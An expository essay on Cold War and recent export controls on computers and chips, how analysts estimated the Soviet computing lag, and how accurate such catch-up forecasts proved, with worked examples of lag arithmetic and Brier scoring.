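# Forecasts of technological catch-up under export denial, and how accurate they turned out to be

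## Export denial and the forecasts made about it

Export denial means withholding products, tools or know-how from a rival. Governments do it by law, forbidding sales to a named country or requiring a licence for each one. Companies do it by declining to sell, license or show their technology to a potential competitor. Neither method works forever, because a rival with enough money and engineers can usually learn to make what it was denied. Those who withhold a technology therefore want to know how far behind the rival is and how many years the gap will last. Analysts have been estimating both since the Cold War.

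A typical forecast dates from 1977. The Soviet Union had spent three years trying to buy a Cyber 76, a $13 million computer from the American company Control Data, for a United Nations weather-forecasting project. Control Data wanted the sale and offered to have its own technicians tend the machine. Defense Department scientists objected because the US military used a related model for satellite and codebreaking work, and the Carter administration refused the licence. In its report on the decision, Time put Soviet computing three to ten years behind American, depending on the branch of technology, and said the gap was not closing.

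Western defence relied on a technological lead over the Soviet bloc. Wallerstein and Snyder (1991), in *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*, trace this strategy to the early 1950s, when NATO gave up on matching the bloc soldier for soldier and chose to rely on better weapons. They argue that this choice committed the alliance to export denial, because the strategy needed both a steady supply of new technology and a way to keep it from the adversary. NATO was still outnumbered in 1987. In the National Academies' *The Nature of the Problem*, an American expert panel compared NATO's 13,470 rapidly deployable tanks with an estimated 26,900 on the other side. The panel supported denial because it made Soviet weapons harder to upgrade and forced Moscow to pay for its own research, including research that led nowhere. But the panel also thought that export control could be "neither perfect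 nor permanent", which leaves open how well it works and how long it lasts.

### COCOM

Western governments used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to agree on what to deny the Soviet bloc. It began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. COCOM kept its lists and debates secret, but the main list was an open secret. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979) pointed out in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* that some members published national lists almost identical to it. An outsider could also work out the industrial part by taking the published American list and removing the items that only the United States controlled.

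COCOM was not based on a treaty and had no power to punish anyone. American aid held it together at first. In the Battle Act of 1951, the United States threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods east, though it never did so. By the late 1970s the aid had long since dwindled, but the members had stayed.

COCOM kept a list for munitions, a list for atomic energy, and an industrial list for goods with both civilian and military uses, such as computers. The industrial list caused nearly all the arguments. Its strictest part named goods that members would not sell to communist countries without special permission; other parts capped quantities or only required the seller to watch how the buyer used the goods. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, then shrank to 118 by July 1958 and had 149 in 1976.

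A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which could ask COCOM for an exception. Every member had to agree, and they nearly always did. In 1977 the members considered 1,087 requests and rejected 31, and the United States objected in 30 of those 31 cases. The United States also filed about half of all requests itself, probably because American firms led the world in computers and so had the most to sell. The value of the computers that COCOM let through rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977. During the 1970s, then, Communist buyers could get Western computers, but not the fastest ones or the means to make them.

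Ahead of COCOM's 1974 review of computer controls, a White House directive raised the ceiling for routine computer sales from 8 million to 32 million bits per second of "processing data rate", a rough measure of how much data a processor can handle. The CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976) contains the directive's text. The buyer had to promise peaceful use in writing, and the seller had to visit the machine every month, or every quarter for the slower models. Officials would review sales of anything faster case by case. The directive kept the restrictions on know-how, meaning the means to design, develop and produce computers, fast memories and electronic components.

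The distinction between machines and know-how recurs in every later case. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, defines technology as the know-how to define, design, build, maintain and use a product. By this definition, selling a computer transfers technology only to the extent that the buyer can learn the know-how from the machine. A US Defense Department task force similarly recommended in 1976 that export controls concentrate on know-how, key equipment and complete factories instead of finished goods, and Congress wrote the idea into law in 1979.

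After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, COCOM's members agreed to stop proposing exceptions for the Soviet Union. The next settlement on computers took effect in January 1985, after a decade of argument. It ended controls on the cheapest computers, including the Apple II and Radio Shack's TRS-80 (Lachica 1985, *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S.*). For low-level computers that processed 5 to 15 million bits per second, each government could decide alone and report afterwards. Above 48 million, any of the 15 members could veto a sale (Mann 1985, *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*).

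These thresholds contained implicit forecasts. For each item under review, American technical groups compared what the United States, its allies, the neutral countries and the communist countries could make, and judged how easily a buyer could work out the production method from the product. Setting a limit too high gives away an advantage, and setting it too low bans what the rival already makes. Even a correctly estimated limit becomes outdated if it is fixed, because ordinary computers keep getting faster. A National Academies (1991) panel on computers found that the fixed thresholds for supercomputers had become outdated in this way.

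Exporters also evaded COCOM's controls. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes false declarations, shipments through third countries, and a sale in the early 1980s in which the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state firm Kongsberg supplied equipment that made Soviet submarines quieter. The 1987 panel, in the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, called the monitoring of exports to third countries the system's weakest link. An estimate that assumes a tight embargo will therefore tend to place the rival further behind than it is.

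With the Cold War over, the 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close COCOM, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Russia was a founding member of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement.

### State embargo and supplier refusal

The best-documented cases of export denial in computing and chips differ in kind, so treating them as repetitions of one experiment would be a mistake.

The Soviet Union faced a state embargo, a government rule that forbids sales to a named country or requires a licence for them. The Cyber 76 affair is the clearest example, because the government blocked a sale that both buyer and seller wanted. Commercial caution also limited what the Soviet Union could buy. French officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that companies' fear of creating new competitors did more than COCOM to keep the most sophisticated technology out of Soviet hands.

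Japan belonged to COCOM and so was one of the countries imposing the embargo, and no Western government set out to keep it from making computers or chips. Its chipmakers mainly faced supplier refusal, meaning a company's own decision not to sell, license or show its technology to a would-be competitor. By 1987, according to the National Academies' *The Changing Global Economic and Technological Environment*, Japanese firms held well over half the world market for dense memory chips, and some of the best American supercomputers ran on chips that only Japan made.

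South Korea did not belong to COCOM, but it was an American ally and not a target of the embargo. A Korean firm that wanted to make memory chips, as Samsung did in the 1980s, had to find a foreign company willing to license a design. In one respect this was a weaker barrier than an embargo, which binds every company that owns a technology. Without an embargo, one company could end the denial by signing a contract, even if all the others refused. A forecast for a Korean chipmaker was therefore partly a guess about the commercial motives of American and Japanese firms.

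Since 2019, China has faced a state embargo, imposed in stages, on advanced chips and the tools for making them. The early steps were narrow. The United States restricted sales to the telecoms company Huawei, and the Netherlands did not license exports of the most advanced chip-printing machines. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts how the United States tightened controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China from October 2022, and later extended restrictions to other places from which the goods might be diverted. Like COCOM's rules, these use performance thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that they have a familiar weakness, because they assume that officials can check who ends up with a chip after the sale but provide no means of doing so. China is a very different target from the Soviet Union. It sells its products to the world,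 recruits engineers abroad and controls materials that other countries need, and Galeev and Sastry point out that the Soviet Union could do none of this on a comparable scale.

### The computers and chips in question

A mainframe is a large central computer that serves a whole organisation, such as a bank or a ministry. A supercomputer is one of the fastest machines of its day, used by people with enormous amounts of arithmetic to do, such as weather forecasters, weapons designers and codebreakers. A microprocessor is a computer's central processor on a single chip. Microprocessors first went on sale in the early 1970s, and as they spread, a country's position in computing came to depend less on assembling big machines well and more on making chips well.

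The other chip that matters here is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which holds the data a computer is working on. Makers count DRAM generations by capacity, which usually quadruples at each step: 64K bits, 256K, 1 megabit, 4 megabits. DRAM makers are easier to compare than makers of most technologies, because their chips do much the same job and anyone can look up when each company shipped a given generation.

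Chipmakers print circuits on silicon with light, a process called lithography. They coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto it, etch away what the pattern leaves uncovered, and repeat this many times. Shorter wavelengths of light print finer lines. The older kind of advanced machine uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV) at 193 nanometres, and the immersion version puts a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The newest kind uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) at 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells it.

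A node is the industry's label for a generation of chip manufacturing, such as 7 nm or 5 nm. The number once corresponded to a physical dimension on the chip but no longer does, and one company's 7 nm process may not match another's.

Yield is the share of manufactured chips that work. If a wafer holds 500 chips, a factory gets 400 good ones at a yield of 80 percent and 100 at 20 percent, so the wafer cost per good chip is four times as high at the lower yield. Two factories can both truthfully announce a chip at the same node even if only one can make it at a commercially viable cost.

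### What a catch-up forecast claims

The 1977 estimate of Soviet computing contains two separate claims, that it was "three to ten years behind" and that the gap was "not closing". Either could be wrong even if the other was right.

When analysts say a country is some number of years behind, they usually mean the lag, the time since the leader first reached the follower's current level. Estimates for computing range widely because it includes many technologies, and a country may be close behind in one and far behind in another. The present gap can in principle be observed directly, but this is hard with a secretive rival, so analysts rely on exhibitions, manuals and the occasional captured or purchased machine.

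Direction means whether the gap is growing or shrinking. It is easy to misjudge because a follower can make a lot of progress without narrowing the gap. Suppose a country builds computers in 1970 that match the leader's from 1965, and computers in 1980 that match the leader's from 1975. Its computers have improved greatly, but it is still five years behind. Someone who follows only the announcements in the newspaper will think it is catching up.

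Many forecasts also give a year by which the rival will reach a milestone, such as making a particular chip or its own lithography machine. The 1977 estimate contained no such date. A date makes a forecast testable, but only if the forecaster has said what counts as reaching the milestone, since a working prototype, a first delivery to a customer and volume production at an acceptable yield may be years apart. Reaching the milestone is also not the same as catching up, because the leader will have advanced in the meantime.

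A government deciding whether to refuse a licence also needs to estimate how large the gap would have been without the denial, and this is the hardest claim to support. Suppose the rival is eight years behind under an embargo. If it would have been seven years behind with free trade, the embargo has added one year to the gap. If it would have been two years behind, the embargo has added six. An analyst can observe the eight-year gap, at least roughly, but not the gap that would have existed under free trade.

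Export denial could either slow or speed up a rival's catch-up. It deprives the rival of good machines to use and copy, but it also gives the rival's own producers a protected market and a reason to develop substitutes. The 1987 panel saw a mild form of the second effect in countries friendly to the United States. In every European country it visited, it heard of companies switching to non-American suppliers for items under US control, and where no such supplier existed, many companies were trying to develop one.

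Historians disagree about how much of the Soviet gap the embargo caused. Goodman stresses Moscow's early decision to keep its distance from the American-led computer world, while Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that Western controls and Soviet policy together widened the gap far more than anyone had expected. Both accounts fit a lag of three to ten years, but they imply very different effects from denying the Soviets a Cyber 76.

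## How "years behind" is measured and how a forecast is scored

A lag in years comes from comparing two histories of improvement. Suppose that one number, such as operations per second, captures how good a computer is. Let P_L(t) be the performance of the leader's best machine in year t, and P_F(t) the performance of the follower's best. The lag L is then the number of years that satisfies

P_F(t) = P_L(t − L)

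If the follower's best machine of 1984 performs like the leader's best machine of 1977, L is seven years.

### From a lag to a date

The same lag in years can mean a large or small performance gap, depending on how fast the leader improves. If the leader's performance doubles every d_L years, a lag of L years means its machines are 2^(L/d_L) times better than the follower's. With a lag of seven years and a doubling time of two years, they are about 11 times better. With a doubling time of five years, they would be only 2.6 times better.

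The follower has to go through the same 3.5 doublings to reach the leader's present level. If each one takes the follower d_F years, the total is L × d_F/d_L. A follower that doubles every three years needs 10.5 years. By then that level is 10.5 years out of date, so the lag has grown from 7 years to 10.5, or by four months for every year that passed.

The general rule follows from the same reasoning. In one calendar year the follower completes 1/d_F of a doubling, and the leader once needed d_L/d_F years to cover that ground. The follower therefore advances d_L/d_F years along the leader's history while the calendar advances one, and the lag changes by 1 − d_L/d_F a year. Here are three followers that all start seven years behind a leader with a doubling time of two years:

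| Follower's doubling time | Time to reach leader's present level | Change in lag per year | Lag after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 10.5 years | 4 months longer | 10.3 years |
| 2 years | 7 years | none | 7 years |
| 1.5 years | 5.25 years | 4 months shorter | 3.7 years |

The follower in the middle row improves at the same rate as the leader, so it never closes the gap. The fast follower in the bottom row reaches the leader's present level in just over five years but needs 21 to catch up with the leader. Forecasts of five and 21 years for the same country could therefore both be right, if the first is for reaching the leader's present level and the second is for catching up.

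Catch-up dates are also very sensitive to growth rates. If the fast follower doubled every 1.9 years instead of every 1.5, it would need about 133 years to catch up. Its time to reach the leader's present level would rise only from 5.25 years to 6.65. Nobody can measure a secretive rival's doubling time to within a few months, so a forecast date for full catch-up is much less reliable than one for matching an existing product.

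Soviet computing looked like the top row. Goodman judged in 1979 that Soviet industry was taking longer to re-create selected Western systems than the West had taken to build them, so d_F > d_L. Tech Monitor, a computer trade publication, reported that a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had admitted that even a fivefold increase in the electronics industry's capacity by 1995 would only hold the lag steady. Janouch, in *The Crisis in Soviet Computer Science*, retells a Moscow joke in which Soviet hosts ask visiting Japanese experts how long it will take to catch up with Japan. The experts had thought 15 or 20 years, but after seeing the industry they say forever. A country can have a lag of 15 or 20 years and still never catch up, because the lag and the time to catch up are different measures.

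### How the CIA measured Soviet computers

The formulas assume that one number captures performance and that performance grows smoothly, but analysts who had to estimate a real lag could assume neither. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology: Little Prospect for Catching Up*, a secret paper from March 1985, used dates instead. It matched a Soviet civilian product with the American product that did the same job, then subtracted the year of the first American delivery from the year of the first Soviet delivery. The paper used civilian machines because the CIA knew more about them, and assumed that military general-purpose computers were at a similar level.

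Soviet copying made it easier to pair Soviet machines with American ones. The Soviet Union and its East European allies modelled their joint family of Ryad mainframes on IBM's System/360 and System/370. Soviet minicomputers, the smaller machines that ran factories and laboratories, followed designs from the American companies Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard. For microprocessors, the CIA matched nine Soviet chips to American originals and found delays of 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 and 7 years. The analysts summarised this as a lag of four to six years, which fairly describes the middle of the list but leaves out the three chips with delays of 3, 7 and 7 years.

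Their estimates for the main components were as follows.

| Component | Soviet lag | Extra years for quantity and quality |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor random-access memory | 3–5 years | at least several |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years | no separate figure |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years | several |
| Large software systems | 5–10 years | no separate figure |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years | about 4 |
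| High-performance magnetic disks | about 10 years | no separate figure |
| Magnetic tape drives | 18 years | no separate figure |

Someone who asked in 1985 how far behind the Soviet Union was in computing could have been told three years or eighteen. The choice of component explained only part of the difference.

The mainframe row shows that even for a single product, the lag depends on how it is measured. The Soviet machines were first delivered seven to eight years after IBM's. When the CIA also considered how many machines ordinary users received, how well they worked and how much performance they gave for the price, it put the lag at 11 or 12 years. Dates of first delivery also don't reflect production volume. Digital Equipment had nearly 100,000 of its PDP-11 minicomputers installed by the end of 1981, while the Soviet industry, which was struggling with yield and reliability, hoped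 to be making 1,000 copies and related models a year by 1982. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the analysts suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller.

Factory capacity can mislead as badly as delivery dates. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for plated-wire memory, an expensive type that resists radiation. It was rated at 120 million bits a year, more than the plants in Japan. In its first 18 months it made fewer than 8 million bits, less than 5 percent of what the rating implied, because Soviet metals were not good enough. An analyst who compared capacity would have placed the Soviet Union ahead of Japan, which had just abandoned the product.

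Tape drives have the longest lag in the table partly because the analysts calculated it differently. The best drives in the Soviet bloc in 1984 stored 1,600 bits per inch, and IBM had first released comparable equipment in 1966, so the analysts counted 18 years. For mainframes they counted only up to the Soviet product's first delivery, which leaves out the years users then waited for something better. If a Soviet machine came out in 1978, seven years after its American model, and nothing replaced it, its users were 13 years behind by 1984. Some of the difference between eight years and eighteen therefore comes from the method of counting. American users had had drives with nearly four times the density since 1973, however, so the bloc really was far behind in tape.

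The measured gap also depends on who counts as the follower. Soviet engineers announced a 200-megabyte disk drive about ten years after IBM's equivalent, but Bulgaria had started low-volume production of a comparable drive about four years before that. The gap in disks was therefore about ten years for the Soviet Union but about six for the Soviet bloc.

Finally, the analysts warned that operations per second, or any other single measure, was too simple, because a computer's performance depends on what it is doing. Western engineers who built disks into computer systems thought that, with the disks then available to the Soviets, any machine faster than about 5 million operations a second would lose much of its speed waiting for data. Published speeds were also unreliable. Open literature often listed the SM-4, a Soviet minicomputer, at 800,000 operations a second, but other Soviet sources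 gave 215,000, which the analysts found more realistic. If the leader's speed doubles every two years, the choice between these figures changes the estimated lag by nearly four years.

### Choosing what to compare

Comparing product dates gives an accurate lag only if the analyst compares the right products. The Ural-10 was the first Soviet attempt at a compatible family of computers, meaning machines of different sizes that could all run the same programs. Production began in 1965, at about the same time as IBM's System/360, which was also a compatible family. Comparing these two gives no Soviet lag. But Goodman argues that the Ural's real counterpart was IBM's older 1400 series, which had appeared in quantity in 1960 and 1961, because the Ural machines resembled it much more closely and its success had probably prompted the Soviet decision to build them. On this comparison the lag was four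 or five years. The Ural and System/360 were also produced in very different quantities. IBM built more than 35,000 System/360 machines by 1970, and Goodman doubts that Soviet factories ever built more than 1,000 Urals.

Even when everyone agrees that a machine is a copy, it can be unclear which model it copied. The CIA's analysts knew that the SM-4 minicomputer of the early 1980s copied a Digital Equipment model four years older. They thought the original SM-4 might have copied an earlier model, which would make the lag five years.

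"Functionally equivalent" is also a loose standard. The Ryad mainframes had the same instruction set as IBM's machines and could run IBM's programs. Goodman calls this functional duplication and distinguishes it from full reverse engineering, which would mean copying the machine down to its circuits and manufacturing it in quantity at a reasonable cost. No one had done that with a major computer system. A Ryad machine could therefore count as equivalent to a System/360 even though Goodman found it less reliable.

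Goodman distinguishes the technological frontier, the best machine a country can build, from what computers actually do for their users. In 1979 the Soviet Union did badly by the first standard, but it had become the world's second-largest producer of computer hardware and was making more machines than it could support. Many were little used, including one at an agricultural economics institute in Uzbekistan that ran for three hours a day against a norm of fifteen, in a room without air conditioning where it regularly overheated. Measuring the lag by delivery dates would count that computer as equal to an American one in constant use.

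Simple counts have their own problems. The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) estimated that Soviet factories made about 800 computers in 1970 and American factories about 16,000. That 20-to-1 ratio can't be converted into years without knowing when American factories were making 800 a year. Counting this way also gives a desk-sized computer the same weight as a giant one. By 1985 the CIA had an example of how misleading this could be. Soviet engineers were building five to ten of their large Elbrus computers a year, about as many as the average of seven supercomputers a year delivered by the American company Cray Research, but the Elbrus was far less powerful.

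All of this stemmed from poor access. Goodman noted that Western visitors mostly saw installations that were much better than average, and that outsiders knew very little about how well the military and other privileged users did. When the CIA published specifications for the newer Ryad machines, its analysts had never examined a machine to confirm any of the figures, and they suspected that the figures were too optimistic. Visitors to showpieces will therefore underestimate the typical lag, while analysts who never see the secret machines may overestimate the lag in the places that matter most to a defence ministry.

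### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if people can later agree on what happened. For *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a researcher at the American grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy collected old predictions to see which ones could be checked. A 1977 prediction that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't be checked because it doesn't define "reliable". Other predictions are clear enough, but the data needed to check them is missing. A 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 was hard to settle because one of the two available sources counted people from 15, and the sources disagreed anyway.

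A catch-up forecast can be scored if it states a measurable result and a deadline. "A company in the country will ship 100,000 working 1-megabit DRAMs to outside customers by the end of 1990" will turn out true or false, while "the country will soon master advanced memory chips" is too vague to check. If the forecaster adds a probability, such as 60 percent, readers can judge the confidence as well as the claim.

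The simplest score for a dated forecast is the error in years, taken here as the actual date minus the forecast date. If an analyst expects a rival's first delivery in 1988 and it comes in 1991, the error is plus three, and the analyst overrated the rival. An error of minus three means the delivery came three years earlier than forecast. Errors of plus four and minus four average to zero, which shows that the analyst had no consistent bias, but the average size of the error is four years. A three-year error is worse on a forecast made four years ahead than on one made twenty years ahead. Rivals never reach some milestones. If a rival still has not made in 1995 what an analyst expected in 1988, the error is at least seven years and rising. Dropping such cases because they have no final date would make forecasts that overrated the rival look more accurate than they were.

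Wide ranges are hard to get wrong. Time's 1977 range of three to ten years would still have covered every component in the CIA's 1985 table except tape drives. The direction of the gap needs a separate score of right or wrong, depending on whether the forecaster correctly expected the lag to grow, shrink or stay the same. A forecaster should also beat a naive baseline. For direction, the baseline is that the lag stays the same. For the date when a rival will copy the next product, it is that copying will take as long as it did for the last one.

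The Brier score is the usual measure of accuracy for forecasts that come with a probability. It is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The average over all forecasts runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1, which means every forecast was made with complete certainty and was wrong.

Suppose an analyst makes three forecasts about a rival:

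- A first delivery by 1988, with a probability of 90 percent. It happens, and the score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
- Volume production by 1990, with a probability of 70 percent. It does not happen, and the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.
- Full catch-up by 1992, with a probability of 20 percent. It does not happen, and the score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04.

The analyst's average score is 0.18, somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have gotten by answering 50 percent every time. Nearly all of the error came from the one confident forecast that was wrong.

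Because the error is squared, analysts get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. An analyst who thinks an event has a 70 percent chance should expect a score of 0.21 from saying 70 percent. Claiming certainty would give a perfect score of 0 seven times out of ten and the worst score of 1 the other three, for an expected score of 0.30.

A vaguely worded forecast has no score of its own, because the score depends on what number the reader takes the words to mean. In 1961, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, their staff put the odds of success at about 30 percent, but the Chiefs wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who had drafted the assessment, thought readers would take this to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as encouragement. The landing failed,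 so a forecast of 30 percent scores 0.09, which is good. If a reader took "a fair chance" to mean 70 percent, the same forecast scores 0.49.

A vague event makes a forecast as hard to score as vague odds do. The CIA's 1985 paper put the chances of a major Soviet breakthrough in fields such as optical computing at "about even", which can easily be read as 50 percent, but no one could say what would have counted as major.

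### How accurate intelligence forecasts have been

Few intelligence agencies score their forecasts, and the best evidence comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) examined reports on the Middle East and Africa written by 15 analysts in the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit between March 2005 and December 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave their forecasts probabilities on a fixed scale from 0 to 10, which did not appear in the finished reports. Outside experts later determined what had happened.

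Even here, many forecasts could not be scored. The reports contained 2,315 unconditional forecasts. About 16 percent had no number because they used words such as "could" or "might", and about a fifth of the rest were worded too loosely for the outcome to be clear. After a few more exclusions, Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts.

The forecasts were very accurate, falling on the right side of even odds in 94 percent of cases, with an average Brier score of 0.074. Someone who always gave the base rate, meaning how often the forecast events occurred overall, would have scored 0.240. When Mandel and Barnes put the excluded "could" and "might" forecasts back in at 50 percent each, the average rose only to 0.097, so the exclusions did not explain the result.

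They also measured calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur. If an analyst is well calibrated, about 70 percent of the events given a 70 percent chance will happen. A forecaster who always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated, so a useful one must also give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. The Canadian analysts distinguished between the two well. Their stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mostly because they were too cautious. For example, events they called 75 percent likely happened more often than that. They were more cautious on hard questions and on questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that they could remove most of the error afterwards by moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100 percent, so that 75 percent became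 90 percent. They advised other agencies to study their own records before trying this.

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, went through 3,622 forecasts and could code 2,013 of them, this time translating words such as "likely" into numbers. They again found that the forecasts were very well calibrated but not confident enough. To check whether the analysts had simply picked easy topics, they compared the prominent key judgments in the reports with the rest and found them equally accurate. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, reviewed roughly a decade of this research and found that accuracy fell substantially if readers supplied their own meanings for the verbal probabilities, as Kennedy had done.

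Forecasting skill also seems to be a lasting trait. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* scored more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 world events over two years. The same people tended to do well throughout. Reasoning ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability and working in teams all predicted accuracy.

The Canadian forecasts looked at most about a year ahead and mostly concerned political events, so their accuracy doesn't show that forecasts of technological catch-up are probably just as good. A claim about when a rival will master a technology may take five, ten or twenty years to resolve, and there is little evidence about accuracy at that range. The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked political experts for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but when he published his results in 2005 he could report mainly on horizons of one to five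 years. Accuracy declined towards chance as the horizon lengthened, though Open Philanthropy found the decline smaller than people often suppose. Tetlock's experts were also overconfident, while the Canadian analysts were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes suggest that accountability explains the difference, since intelligence analysts have to defend their judgments to sceptical managers and Tetlock's experts were anonymous.

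An Open Philanthropy researcher looked for large, properly scored collections of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found none without serious flaws. Most of the forecasts gave no probabilities, had no baseline for comparison and came from exercises that weren't designed to be checked later. Cold War forecasts of technological catch-up usually have the same defects. Forecasts without probabilities can't be given a Brier score, but many of these predicted a lag, a date or a direction that can now be checked against what happened.

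## Soviet computing: what analysts predicted and what happened

The Soviet Union started out only slightly behind the United States in computing. In 1951 Sergei Lebedev's group in Kiev finished the MESM, the first Soviet computer to store its instructions in memory along with its data. The US Office of Technology Assessment (1979), in *Western Technology in the Soviet Union*, put it less than a year behind the equivalent American machine. Series production of Soviet computers began in 1953, also less than a year behind.

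The Office also reprinted a table by the economist Martin Cave that gives the first generation of Soviet computers a lag of six years, from 1946 to 1952. The American machine of 1946 was presumably ENIAC, a more primitive kind of computer than the MESM because its operators had to rewire it for each new problem. If only stored-program computers are counted, the two countries were near parity.

For later years, Cave paired each Soviet computer with a similar IBM model. The Ural-1 of 1955 was one year behind its IBM counterpart, and the Ural-4 of 1962 was seven years behind. The Nairi-1 of 1964 and the BESM-6 of 1966 were each four years behind.

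Those two four-year lags make the Soviet position in the mid-1960s look better than it was, because very little followed the BESM-6, the fastest Soviet machine of its day. In *Soviet Advanced Technology*, a dissertation written with help from many Soviet computer designers, Wolcott (1993) found that only one other high-performance machine went into series production before the late 1970s. As late as 1988, the Moscow institute that had designed the BESM-6 was testing a new computer with a special mode for running BESM-6 programs, and a factory later built about 70 of the new computers. The modest lag of 1966 grew long because users were still waiting for a successor.

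Soviet planners chose to copy IBM's designs for ordinary data processing. An attempt in 1966–67 to copy IBM's then-current design ended after a few machines. The Soviet Union then joined with Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland to build the Ryad mainframes, which began to appear in late 1972. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the six countries took as long to design and produce the machines and adapt IBM's software as IBM had taken to do the original work. At that pace the lag would stay constant, and the CIA later found a delay of seven to eight years for both Ryad generations.

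Time magazine reported in 1977 that the Soviet Union had spent $10 billion on computers between 1970 and 1975, and that its computer industry had an estimated 80 plants and 300,000 workers.

### Five estimates, 1977 to 1988

Two more official estimates can be compared with those of Time's experts, the Office of Technology Assessment and the CIA. In 1983 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet military technology. Its summary volume is attached to the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984). In December 1988 a committee of the National Research Council, which does studies for the US government, published a report on computers and export controls. Goodman chaired the committee, and Reppert (1988) covered the report for the Associated Press in *Panel Urges More Flexible Controls On Computer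 Exports*.

| Year | Source | Estimated Soviet lag | Yardstick | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Western experts in Time | 3–10 years | Varied by branch of technology | Not closing |
| 1979 | Office of Technology Assessment | 1–7 years for machines of 1955–66, 6–8 for the first Ryads | First production of similar computers | Had not narrowed |
| 1983 | National Intelligence Council | Computing 5–15 years, microelectronics 3–5, military technology overall about 5 | Technology ready for use in a new weapon | Overall gap to narrow, computing possibly to widen |
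| 1985 | CIA | From 3–5 years (memory chips) to 18 (tape drives) | First delivery of equivalent civilian products | To widen |
| 1988 | National Research Council, in Reppert | 5–10 years | "Many computer technologies" taken together | Slow progress at best |

The figures look consistent, but their ranges are too wide to show whether the gap was growing, which was what export officials most wanted to know. A constant lag of seven years in mainframes would fit every row, and a lag that grew from five years in 1977 to ten in 1988 would roughly fit them too.

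The 1983 estimate is the only one in which the analysts expected a gap to shrink. They put Soviet military technology at the Western level of the mid-to-late 1970s, about five years behind, and thought that the gap would be "further narrowed". Their main example of past progress was microelectronics, where they believed the lag had fallen from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to three to five. If it fell from 11 years in 1975 to four in 1983, Soviet chipmakers had made 15 years of American progress in eight. At that rate they would have caught up by about 1988.

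The agencies thought that Soviet microelectronics and computers were unlikely to keep up with Western developments, and expected the gap to narrow in other military fields. They attributed much of the Soviet Union's gains to technology it had bought or stolen in the West. They also believed that it put computer technology into deployed weapons six years faster than the United States did, on average, because it modernised its weapons more often. If so, a lag of five to 15 years in the laboratory could be much smaller in deployed weapons, and in the best cases could disappear.

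The agencies admitted a serious weakness in their forecast. The size of the gap depended on both sides, but they had not studied how American technology would advance. They had assumed only that the United States would keep up a strong programme of military research.

This forecast is hard to score because no one seems to have repeated the measurement on the same basis in the 1990s. The agencies also made a safer prediction, that the Soviet Union would not match or overtake the United States in overall military technology by the 1990s. This was right, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

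The 1988 estimate shows how a reported lag can reach the public as a forecast of catch-up. The committee put the Soviet Union five to ten years behind. It added that if Mikhail Gorbachev's economic reforms succeeded, Soviet industry might eventually meet its customers' demand, though this would take a long time. One of the two Associated Press stories appeared under the headline "Soviets May Catch Up In Computers", but an industry can meet demand while its technology is still ten years behind.

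### The supercomputer forecasts

In their clearest predictions about supercomputers, made in March 1985, CIA analysts said that the Soviet Union would not have one until 1985 at the earliest and would probably build one within three years. They expected it to be the Elbrus-2, then under development at the institute that had produced the BESM-6, and suspected that its designers were still trying to perfect a prototype.

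Both predictions came true. Wolcott dates the first working Elbrus-2 prototypes to 1984. A two-processor version went through state testing, the official trial of a new design, in 1985. The full ten-processor machine was running in February 1986, and full series production began in 1987.

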